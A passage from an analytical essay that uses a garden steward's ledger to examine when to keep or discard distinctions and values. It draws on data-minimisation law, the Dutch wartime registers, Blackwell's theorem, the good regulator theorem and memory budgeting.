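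Seltzer and Anderson offer more direct evidence. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and they think the best explanation is that many refugees avoided registering. This is hard to reconcile with Croes's statement that hardly anyone refused. Croes also found no difference in survival between Dutch and German Jews nationally, but took the names from registration lists, which would omit anyone who had not registered.

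After the war, the Dutch authorities removed religion from the census and the population register. They also destroyed the 1941 forms, and in 1946 they told municipalities to send in the cards marked "J" for destruction. But many municipalities had kept copies of other lists they had made for the German police. Croes and Peter Tammes used these copies to work out survival rates in 306 municipalities. In *Surviving the holocaust*, Tammes (2017) later linked a list of more than 77,000 Jewish inhabitants of Amsterdam to post-war records and found that about three-quarters had been killed. Seltzer and Anderson note that population statistics also served as evidence at the trials of Nazi war criminals. Destroying the lists earlier might have saved lives, but destroying them after the war could only have removed evidence.

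### Data minimisation

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) allows an organisation to hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. The United Kingdom has the same principle, and its data protection regulator, the ICO, explains that organisations must not collect personal data on the "off-chance" that it will be useful later.

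The rule still allows an organisation to hold information for a foreseeable event that might never happen, provided it can justify doing so. In the ICO's example, an employer can keep a record of the blood groups of staff who do hazardous work, even though it tries to prevent accidents and may never need the record. It would have no good reason to record the blood groups of its office staff.

The rule therefore excludes keeping data for uses that nobody can yet name, which Steele and Stefánsson would put in a catch-all and give a probability. It does not exclude keeping something just because it is unlikely to be used. One reason to treat personal data more strictly is that the organisation usually benefits from a new use, while the people in its files suffer from a new misuse, so an organisation that weighed only its own gains and losses would keep too much. This reason does not apply to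 a steward whose records describe plants and who would bear any loss.

Another of the ICO's examples involves a record like the short note the steward could keep instead of the old values. A debt collection agency looking for one person gathers information about several people with similar names. When it rules someone out, it should delete most of what it collected about them, but keep enough to avoid pursuing that person again.

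Seltzer and Anderson report two objections to leaving sensitive entries out of official records. First, it is hard to predict which entries someone will misuse, since persecutors have sometimes picked out people by education, by literacy or for living in a city. Uncertainty about future uses therefore makes it harder to decide what to delete as well as what to keep. Second, leaving out an entry can hide discrimination. In the United States and Britain, some of the strongest supporters of more detailed records speak for groups at risk, because programmes to make up for past discrimination need the figures.

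The European rules may change. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that member states have agreed a negotiating position that would let organisations process sensitive personal data when developing and operating AI systems, with added safeguards. The European Parliament has yet to agree its own.

### Distrusting one's later self

Even the person who made a record may misuse it. A commenter on *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* thinks the case for keeping options open is strongest when the options are one's own, but adds that even then one may become selfish or lose one's ideals.

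Kreps's theory of menus assumes that adding an item never makes a menu worse. Dekel and colleagues drop this assumption. They mention three reasons for preferring a shorter menu: commitment may bring a strategic advantage, some items may be tempting, and a long menu may be hard to think through. In their version, some possible future utility functions can count negatively. The more a later self with one of those functions would enjoy a menu, the less the present self wants it.

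Dekel and colleagues give the example of someone who fears that a sweet snack will be tempting in some circumstances and a salty one in others. Suppose a menu with only a healthy snack is worth 5, and each unhealthy snack added lowers that by 2. Adding either unhealthy snack gives a menu worth 3, but combining those two menus gives one worth only 1. Gul and Pesendorfer's earlier theory of temptation rules this out, because it requires the combined menu to rank between the two. Dekel and colleagues also prove that when menus can include lotteries, an agent's choices between menus show which of its possible later selves count negatively.

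The steward who was about to spend a year at a nursery that grows only A has a similar problem. Paying for sorted A plants afterwards gains 1 per plant if the steward learned something during the year, but loses 3 by present values if the steward only became attached to A.

If the two are equally likely, being able to buy sorted plants is worth (0.5 × 1) − (0.5 × 3) = −1. The steward should then sign a contract for mixed lots before leaving. Keeping the choice open is better only if the chance of learning something is above 75%. A contract also protects better than burning the ledger, because a year of seeing A plants every day could change the steward's preferences even without the ledger.

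Binding yourself in advance can make sense even if you trust your later self. Suppose sorting costs the nursery 0.5 per plant. If the nursery knows that the steward values A at 10 and a random plant at 6, it can charge 3.99 for sorting and leave the steward a gain of 0.01. If the steward has signed a binding agreement never to pay more than 1 for sorting, and the nursery knows this, it does best to charge 1, and the steward gains 3. The steward might do equally well by keeping the values hidden from the nursery.

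### Distinction, value and access

The steward can keep or give up three things separately: a way of telling A from B, the values 10 and 2, and access to either. Suppose labels on the beds identify the two kinds and a ledger records their values. A steward who burns the ledger but leaves the labels can still ask the garden's owners which kind they prefer. If the labels are lost and the ledger survives, the steward knows that one kind is worth five times as much as the other but can't tell which beds hold it. Leaving both records with a solicitor preserves them but temporarily stops the steward from using them.

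Replacing the 10 and the 2 with a 6 leaves the labels in place, and they would be enough for the garden's thief if he already knew what each kind was worth. Merging the values would not have protected people in the Dutch case either, because the occupiers brought their own values and needed only a way to identify people and find out where they lived. The case is therefore a reason not to keep certain records about individuals, or not to leave them within reach, but it is not a reason to avoid having separate values.

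Other objections do count against the stored values. For instance, perhaps nobody has tested the 10 and the 2, and acting on wrong values can be worse than having none. But that is no reason to remove the labels, because the steward would need them to test the values.

The objection that options fail when they are most needed is mainly about who has access to them. A careless successor makes the ledger useless only if nobody else can act on it, so the steward could give the owners a copy. A steward who distrusts their own later self has the same problem, and can solve it by restricting what that self may do while keeping everything they know about the plants.

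Restricting access can be an alternative to deletion. For AI systems that cannot permanently delete personal information, the ICO advises storing it "out of reach" and restricting access, or making it anonymous. Seltzer and Anderson describe a survey that kept answers in one file, respondents' identities in a second, and the only link between them in a third, which was held abroad where domestic courts could not demand it.

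Removing names from records may not be enough to protect the people in them. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, which helped the army intern them. Confidentiality laws can fail too. The United States set aside census confidentiality in both world wars, and in the second the bureau's director was willing to ignore the law even before Congress changed it.

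We can include a lock in the earlier calculation. With a 90% chance of a careful steward and a possible theft of ten plants, keeping the values was worth −0.17. Suppose a free lock keeps out 80% of dishonest stewards, but also 10% of careful ones who have lost the key. Keeping is then worth

0.1 × [(0.9 × 0.9 × 5) − (0.1 × 0.2 × 40) − 0.2] − 0.2 = 0.105.

If the lock stops only 20% of dishonest stewards, the result is −0.135, and the steward should discard the values after all. Keeping the values is worthwhile only if the lock stops at least 54% of dishonest stewards. The decision therefore depends on how well the lock works when a dishonest steward is in charge, and that steward may be able to change the lock.

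## Choosing which distinctions to keep

So far the steward has considered each distinction separately, as though the ledger had room for every one worth maintaining. An agent with limited memory also has to choose between distinctions, since keeping one may leave no room for another. The choice depends on which decisions the agent expects to face.

### If keeping were free

A partition divides the possible states of the world into cells, and a finer partition splits some of those cells further. An agent that can tell the finer cells apart can imitate one that knows only the coarser cells by ignoring the extra detail. It can therefore do at least as well in every decision problem, and it does strictly better in some. For example, if the finer partition splits a cell in two, the agent that can tell the two parts apart will do better in a bet on which one contains the true state.

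In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved more generally that record F is at least as useful as record G in every decision problem if and only if someone could imitate G by adding random noise to F. *Two Representations of Information Structures and Their Comparisons* (Green and Stokey, 1978) explains that a finer partition always meets this condition. A record can also meet it without being a finer partition. For example, a careful look at a plant's flowers may be more informative than a glance at its leaves, even though nobody could tell from the flowers what the leaves looked like.

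A numerical example from QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online economics lecture, fits a steward who judges a plant's kind by the colour of its flowers. Half the plants are A's, and the colours have these probabilities:

| | White | Cream | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Kind B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Suppose an assistant records each flower only as "white" or "yellow", and tosses a coin when a flower is cream. The assistant then records an A as white with probability 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, and a B as yellow with the same probability. Nobody can tell from the record which flowers were cream.

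The steward guesses a plant's kind correctly 75% of the time with either record. But the full record is more useful when the steward can accept or decline a bet that wins 1 if the guess is right and loses 2 if it is wrong. With the full record, the steward declines when the flower is cream and bets on the other 70% of plants, where the guess is right six times in seven. The average gain over all plants is 0.7 × (6/7 − 2/7) = 0.4 per plant. With the assistant's record, the steward can't single out the doubtful plants, so the average gain from betting is only 0.75 − (2 × 0.25) = 0.25 per plant.

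*Revelation Control* (2026) states that, for a fixed set of actions, finer information has positive value exactly when no policy that uses only the coarse information is already optimal. Blackwell's comparison covers every conceivable set of actions and ignores the resources needed to keep a record. Following it would lead an agent to keep every distinction, while considering only today's actions would give the agent reason to discard any distinction that doesn't affect its present choices. An agent with limited memory needs to consider the range of problems it might plausibly face. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) describes economic research that similarly restricts the class of decision problems, but does so to rank sources of information that Blackwell's condition leaves unranked.

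### A memory for problems not yet known

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". A regulator is anything that acts to control what a system does. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth points out that they proved much less than their title states. Their theorem implies that the best regulator, if it contains no needless randomness, always responds the same way to the same state of the system. A device that just copied its input could satisfy that condition, and few people would call it a model.

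Wentworth repairs the theorem by adding a limited memory and a delay:

1. The agent receives some information, X, about the state of the world.
2. It stores a memory, M, and loses the rest of X.
3. It receives a later signal, Y, which determines the problem it has to solve.
4. It acts on M and Y alone.

Wentworth then looks for the smallest memory that still allows the best action whatever Y turns out to be. If the possible problems are varied enough, that memory is the agent's posterior, the probabilities it gives to the states of the world after seeing X.

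Suppose a flower bed holds either only A plants or only B plants. In spring the steward inspects it and estimates how likely it is to hold A plants. In autumn a buyer may offer a price per plant for the whole bed.

| Chance that the bed holds A's | Value per plant | If the buyer offers 5 | If the buyer offers 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | Sell | Sell |
| 50% | 6 | Keep | Sell |
| 90% | 9.2 | Keep | Keep |

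If 5 is the only possible offer, the steward can write down "sell" or "keep" in spring and forget the difference between 50% and 90%. If the offer might also be 8, each of the three rows needs a different plan. If it might be any price, the steward has to remember the probability itself. Even 50% and 51% give different values, 6 and 6.08, so at an offer of 6.04 the steward would sell at 50% and keep at 51%.

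The proof depends on whether two sets of observations lead to the same posterior. If they do, they also lead to the same best plan, so a memory that kept them apart would be larger than necessary. If they don't, at least one possible problem has a different best answer under each posterior, which is all that "varied enough" means, so a memory that merged them would sometimes lead to the wrong answer. The steward must therefore remember the 50%, but can forget whether it came from the leaves or the soil.

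Wentworth adds, in a reply to a reader's summary of *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, that a feature can be relevant to a problem without changing the best answer. The agent doesn't need to remember such a feature, just as the steward could leave the orchids out of the frost plans.

A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) objects that a thermostat regulates a room without modelling anything. This counts more against Conant and Ashby's title than against the repaired theorem, because a thermostat always has the same task and can measure the temperature whenever it has to act. Another critic, in *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, questions the repaired theorem's novelty but not its truth, regarding it as an obvious corollary of an earlier theorem about minimal memories.

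A greater limitation here is that the theorem requires optimal action and reduces memory only when the action stays optimal. It therefore doesn't help a steward who has room to record only two of three beds.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) drops the requirement of perfect play and measures how much an agent loses from a bad merger. In its setting, an agent sees some history and then bets on whether an event will happen. The agent's regret is the share of the best attainable success rate that it misses. Say the steward's spring notes made it 90% likely that the north bed holds A's and 10% likely that the south bed does. With the notes, the steward can bet correctly 90% of the time. If the steward can't tell the beds apart, the steward has to bet the same way on both and is right half the time on average. The regret is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44.

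If such pairs come up in a fraction f of the tests, and each probability is at least m away from one half, Nayebi's theorem gives

average regret ≥ f × 2m / (1 + 2m).

With m = 0.4 and f = 0.1, the regret is at least 0.044. An agent that can tolerate a little regret can therefore merge things that its tests rarely separate. No agent has to keep a distinction that makes no difference to any of its tests. Nayebi also proves that if two agents have almost no regret on the same tests, and neither keeps more than those tests require, they must draw the same distinctions between histories.

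The result extends work by Richens and colleagues (2025), who showed how to recover a world model from the behaviour of a capable agent that sees the whole state of its environment. Nayebi's agents may see only part of it. Bets at even odds then reveal only whether an event's probability is above or below one half, but comparing the event with lotteries of many different odds reveals the probability itself, as a full range of offers did for the flower bed.

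### From facts to values

Wentworth and Nayebi prove their theorems for beliefs about the world, and neither applies them to values. We can do so by treating the worth of an A plant and of a B plant as facts the steward once learned, and the plants offered later as the signal Y. The same argument then implies that an agent can safely merge two outcomes only if replacing their two values with a single one would not change the best answer to any problem in the class it expects to face.

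If the steward will only ever buy half-and-half lots, the values 10 and 2 pass the test. The earlier offer of sorted A plants at a cost of 3 makes the difference between those values affect the decision, but at a cost of 5 it would not, because the steward would refuse with or without the separate values. The test therefore depends on likely prices as well as likely inventions.

How much the steward must remember about uncertain values also depends on the class. Averages are enough if the steward must make every choice at once, but if the class includes opportunities to learn, the steward must keep the whole range of possible values.

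*Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) restates the standard result that an exact posterior over the hidden state of the world is enough to compute the best policy for any reward that depends on that state. The agent still needs stored values, because it also has to know the reward, and a perfect record of which beds hold A's does not contain the 10 and the 2.

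The extension's practical weakness is that someone has to say which problems the class contains, and an agent that lists only the problems it can already describe will merge too many outcomes. One plausible problem that separates two outcomes is enough to show that merging them is unsafe, but showing that it is safe requires some reason to think that no future problem will separate them.

### Differences that every future task ignores

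Sometimes an agent does have such a reason. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) studies how far one can compress data for tasks that nobody has specified yet, provided that all of them ignore certain differences. For example, storing the full sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses takes 1,000 bits. If no future question will depend on the order of the tosses, the number of heads is enough, and storing that takes about 6 bits on average.

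No list of future tasks is necessary, because one task is at least as hard as all the others. That task is to say which group of equivalent items the original belonged to, such as "sequences with 507 heads". A memory good enough for this is good enough for every task that ignores the differences within groups. The bits it needs are

bits needed = bits in the data − bits about ignored differences − loss allowed,

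where the loss is a standard measure of how much worse predictions become, also in bits.

Dubois and colleagues tested the idea on photographs with CLIP, a system trained on 400 million images paired with text. They assumed that later tasks would ignore roughly what a detailed caption would leave out. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their compressed versions were 1,104 times smaller than the JPEG files. A classifier using the compressed versions was right 76.3% of the time, compared with 76.1% for a strong system that used the original images. On seven other collections, the compressed versions were 7 to 150 times smaller than the JPEGs. The ratio varied mostly because the JPEGs differed in size while the compressed versions did not. Accuracy fell slightly on some collections, for instance from 82.6% to 80.9% on images of biological tissue.

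These figures depend on the comparison as well as the method. JPEG preserves what a picture looks like to people, which a classifier doesn't need. CLIP's summaries were already about 98 times smaller than the ImageNet JPEGs, and the added compression made them 11 times smaller again. The savings also depend heavily on assumptions about what the tasks will ignore. In an experiment with handwritten digits, three increasingly strong assumptions brought the size down from 185 bits to 79 and then to 6.

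The researchers warn that the discarded information can't be recovered if the tasks change. A summary that keeps only what a caption would mention may not contain enough detail to trace the outline of each object in the picture. They suggest keeping one original copy and compressing the duplicates. A steward whose buyers will always pay by weight can forget which plants are scented, but the sorting machine shows how quickly a new task can make an ignored difference matter.

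### Groupings made for one reward

Han and Tschiatschek (2021), in *Option Transfer and SMDP Abstraction with Successor Features*, tested what happens when an agent groups states for one task and then has to plan for another. Their simulated agent moves between rooms that contain keys, stars and locked doors. Two of the methods they compared use values from a particular task, such as finding a key, to group states. One merges states if every action has nearly the same long-run value in both, and the other merges them if they share a best action of nearly the same value.

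Plans made with these groupings did worse when the reward changed. For example, suppose the key is equally close in two situations, but the star is in different rooms. An agent looking for the key may merge the two situations because they have the same value for it, and it then can't plan a route to the star.

Han and Tschiatschek's own method merges states if each of the agent's skills, such as opening a door, leads to nearly the same places from both. It doesn't use the reward, and its groupings worked well on new tasks while still merging most states, though the rooms used in the tests are a very simple world. They also prove a limit on how much worse a plan made with the merged states can be than the best plan, but only for rewards that are weighted sums of features chosen in advance. If a later task depended on the colour of the doors and nobody had listed colour as a feature, the guarantee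 would not apply.

Merging states can damage an agent's predictions as well as its values. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives an example in which an agent's first action takes it to one of two states. If the agent merges them, the same second action brings a reward of 0 or 1, depending on the first action. A single reward figure for the merged state has to be an average of the two, and the merger alone does not determine the weights. In this case the agent could avoid the problem by remembering its last action, which may be easier than keeping the two states apart.

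An agent still need not favour the most detailed memory it can hold. In a review of learned world models, Kim argues that a description is better only if it preserves what its use requires. A system with limited capacity may use so much of it to reproduce every detail of a picture that too little remains for what affects its actions. Such a system may predict future pictures well but choose its actions badly.

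### A budget for the ledger

When there is not enough room, an agent can rank distinctions by the expected loss that each would prevent, divided by the space it takes up. Suppose the steward's ledger has seven blank pages, and these four distinctions are idle today:

| Distinction | Chance of mattering this year | Loss avoided if it matters | Pages | Expected loss avoided | Per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
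| Can harbour a blight or not | 0.1% | 10,000 | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Kind A or kind B | 6% | 50 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Tall or short | 50% | 8 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Scented or not | 20% | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |

Going down the last column, the steward records the values that depend on blight and on kind, which fill six pages and prevent an expected loss of 13. The threshold for a single distinction only compares the loss it prevents with what it costs to store, and all four distinctions might pass if paper were cheap. But the steward has only seven pages, so adding height would mean giving up blight.

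The choice depends heavily on the 0.1% chance. If it were 0.01%, the expected loss avoided would fall to 1, or 0.25 per page, and blight would rank last. The steward would then record kind and height.

| | If the chance is 1 in 1,000 | If the chance is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Record blight and kind | 13 | 4 |
| Record kind and height | 7 | 7 |

The steward would lose 3 by overestimating the chance and 6 by underestimating it. Experience will hardly help to show which figure is right, because a century in which blight never matters has a probability of about 90% under the higher figure and 99% under the lower one. A steward who thinks the two figures equally likely should use their average, 0.055%. Keeping blight then avoids an expected loss of 5.5, more than the 4 for height, so blight stays in the ledger.

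Ranking distinctions by the expected loss they prevent per page is also only approximately right. If the chance of blight mattering were 0.035%, blight would still rank above height, at 0.875 per page against 0.8. But keeping blight and kind would prevent an expected loss of 6.5 and leave a page empty, while keeping kind and height would fill the ledger and prevent 7. The rule is exact if an agent can keep any fraction of a distinction, and close to exact if each distinction takes up a small part of the budget.

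A more serious difficulty is that some distinctions are useful only together. Suppose scented A's and unscented B's are worth 10 in shade and 2 in sun, and the other plants are worth 2 in shade and 10 in sun. If A's and B's are equally common and half of each kind is scented, knowing only a plant's kind or only its scent gives no reason to prefer either spot, but knowing both does. Ranking the distinctions separately would therefore give each a value of zero. London and Mohseni's stopping rule had the same problem when two rounds of reflection were useful only in combination. Comparing sets of distinctions avoids this, but the number of sets doubles with each distinction added.

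Partial information can seem worthless for a similar reason. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* cites conditions under which the first small amount of information has no marginal value. In the earlier example, the trader's B plants become a bad buy only if the steward is more than 62.5% sure that A is the better kind. If the steward starts at 50%, evidence that might move that to 45% or 55% would not change the decision. An agent that judged the evidence by this first small piece would discard all of it, even though evidence that might move the steward to 10% or 90% would raise the expected value from 7 to 8.1 per plant.

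### Countless distinctions

A tiny chance of mattering later can be a reason to keep a distinction, but nobody can record separate values for every distinction that has such a chance. A steward can divide just 20 plants into two groups in 524,287 ways, and can imagine a future in which any of those divisions matters.

But the chances have to add up to something believable. If the steward expects such a division to matter unexpectedly about once in twenty years, the chances for a single year must add up to 0.05, or about 1 in 10 million for each of the 524,287 divisions. With 50 at stake, keeping an average division would prevent an expected loss of 0.000005 a year. A distinction needs some reason to rank far above this average, such as growers already having names for the two kinds or the owners having asked about them. A natural latent is also a better candidate than an arbitrary grouping,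 since it is more likely to have a counterpart in a new world model.

This reply limits the chances but not the stakes. Someone could propose a series of distinctions, each with ten times the stake of the last and half the chance. With stakes of 10, 100 and 1,000 and chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the expected losses are 5, 25 and 125, and they keep growing. No distinction then ranks highest, because the next one in the series, though less likely to matter, always has a larger expected loss.

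For most distinctions, the agent's own values limit the loss from discarding them. One choice about a plant can lose at most the gap between the merged values, which is 8 for A and B, so anyone who claims that 10,000 depends on this distinction has to describe decisions about at least 1,250 plants. An agent whose values have no upper limit lacks this limit on losses. It needs the probabilities to shrink at least as fast as the stakes grow, and the budget rule can't ensure that, so the objection succeeds against such an agent.

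Even with limited stakes, a ranking tends to place overestimated distinctions too high. A steward might have a hundred distinctions like blight, each with a true chance of 1 in 10,000. If the steward overestimates that chance tenfold for ten of them, those ten go to the top and fill 40 pages, although they are no more useful than the other ninety. When evidence about a distinction is limited, the steward should move the estimate towards the rate for distinctions of the same sort, such as the 3 in 50 from the earlier count.

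### Cheaper ways of keeping

The steward can also keep part of a distinction. Suppose the ledger has a single value of 6 for both kinds. Here is what some cheap additions would allow once someone can separate the plants:

| Addition to the 6 | What the steward can do later | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on the A's and B's | Ask the owners about each kind and act on the answer | The two values |
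| The word "merged" | Recognise that the 6 may hide a difference, and investigate | The two values and a way to tell the kinds apart |
| "Merged, half and half, gap of 8" | Work out that one kind is worth 10 and the other 2 | Which kind is which |
| Old receipts and photographs | Look for differences that nobody thought of at the time | An interpretation of the evidence |

Labels that mark a boundary without assigning a value are enough for an agent that can still consult the people it serves. Recording only the word "merged" takes even less space, and adding the size of the gap also shows how much an investigation could be worth.

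Original evidence takes up the most room, but one collection can serve any number of distinctions. This makes it the best answer to the problem of countless divisions, since the steward can store a photograph of the garden without deciding in advance how to divide the plants. An agent may have plenty of slow, cheap storage for evidence even if its memory for everyday decisions is small. Photographs show what the plants were like but not what they were worth to anyone. Receipts are better evidence of value because they record past choices. Keeping all the original evidence also carries the greatest risk of misuse when it is about people.

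Partial records can prevent more loss with the same number of pages. If a half-page mark telling the steward to ask the owners gives an even chance of recovering the values in time, as the earlier note does, it is worth half as much as the full record. With seven pages, the best plan is to record blight and kind in full and use the remaining page for marks about height and scent. This plan prevents an expected loss of 10 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 16. Recording all four distinctions in full would prevent 19, but would take 15 pages.

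The marks also make a wrong estimate of the chance of blight less harmful. If the chance is really 1 in 10,000, the plan is worth 7, and the best alternative, which records kind and scent in full and marks the other two, is worth 7.5. Overestimating the chance then loses only 0.5, compared with 3 before. A steward who instead chose the alternative when the chance was really 1 in 1,000 would get 12 rather than 16, a loss of 4, compared with 6 before. But if the blight would spread before the owners could reply, its mark would be worth nothing, and the steward would lose 9.
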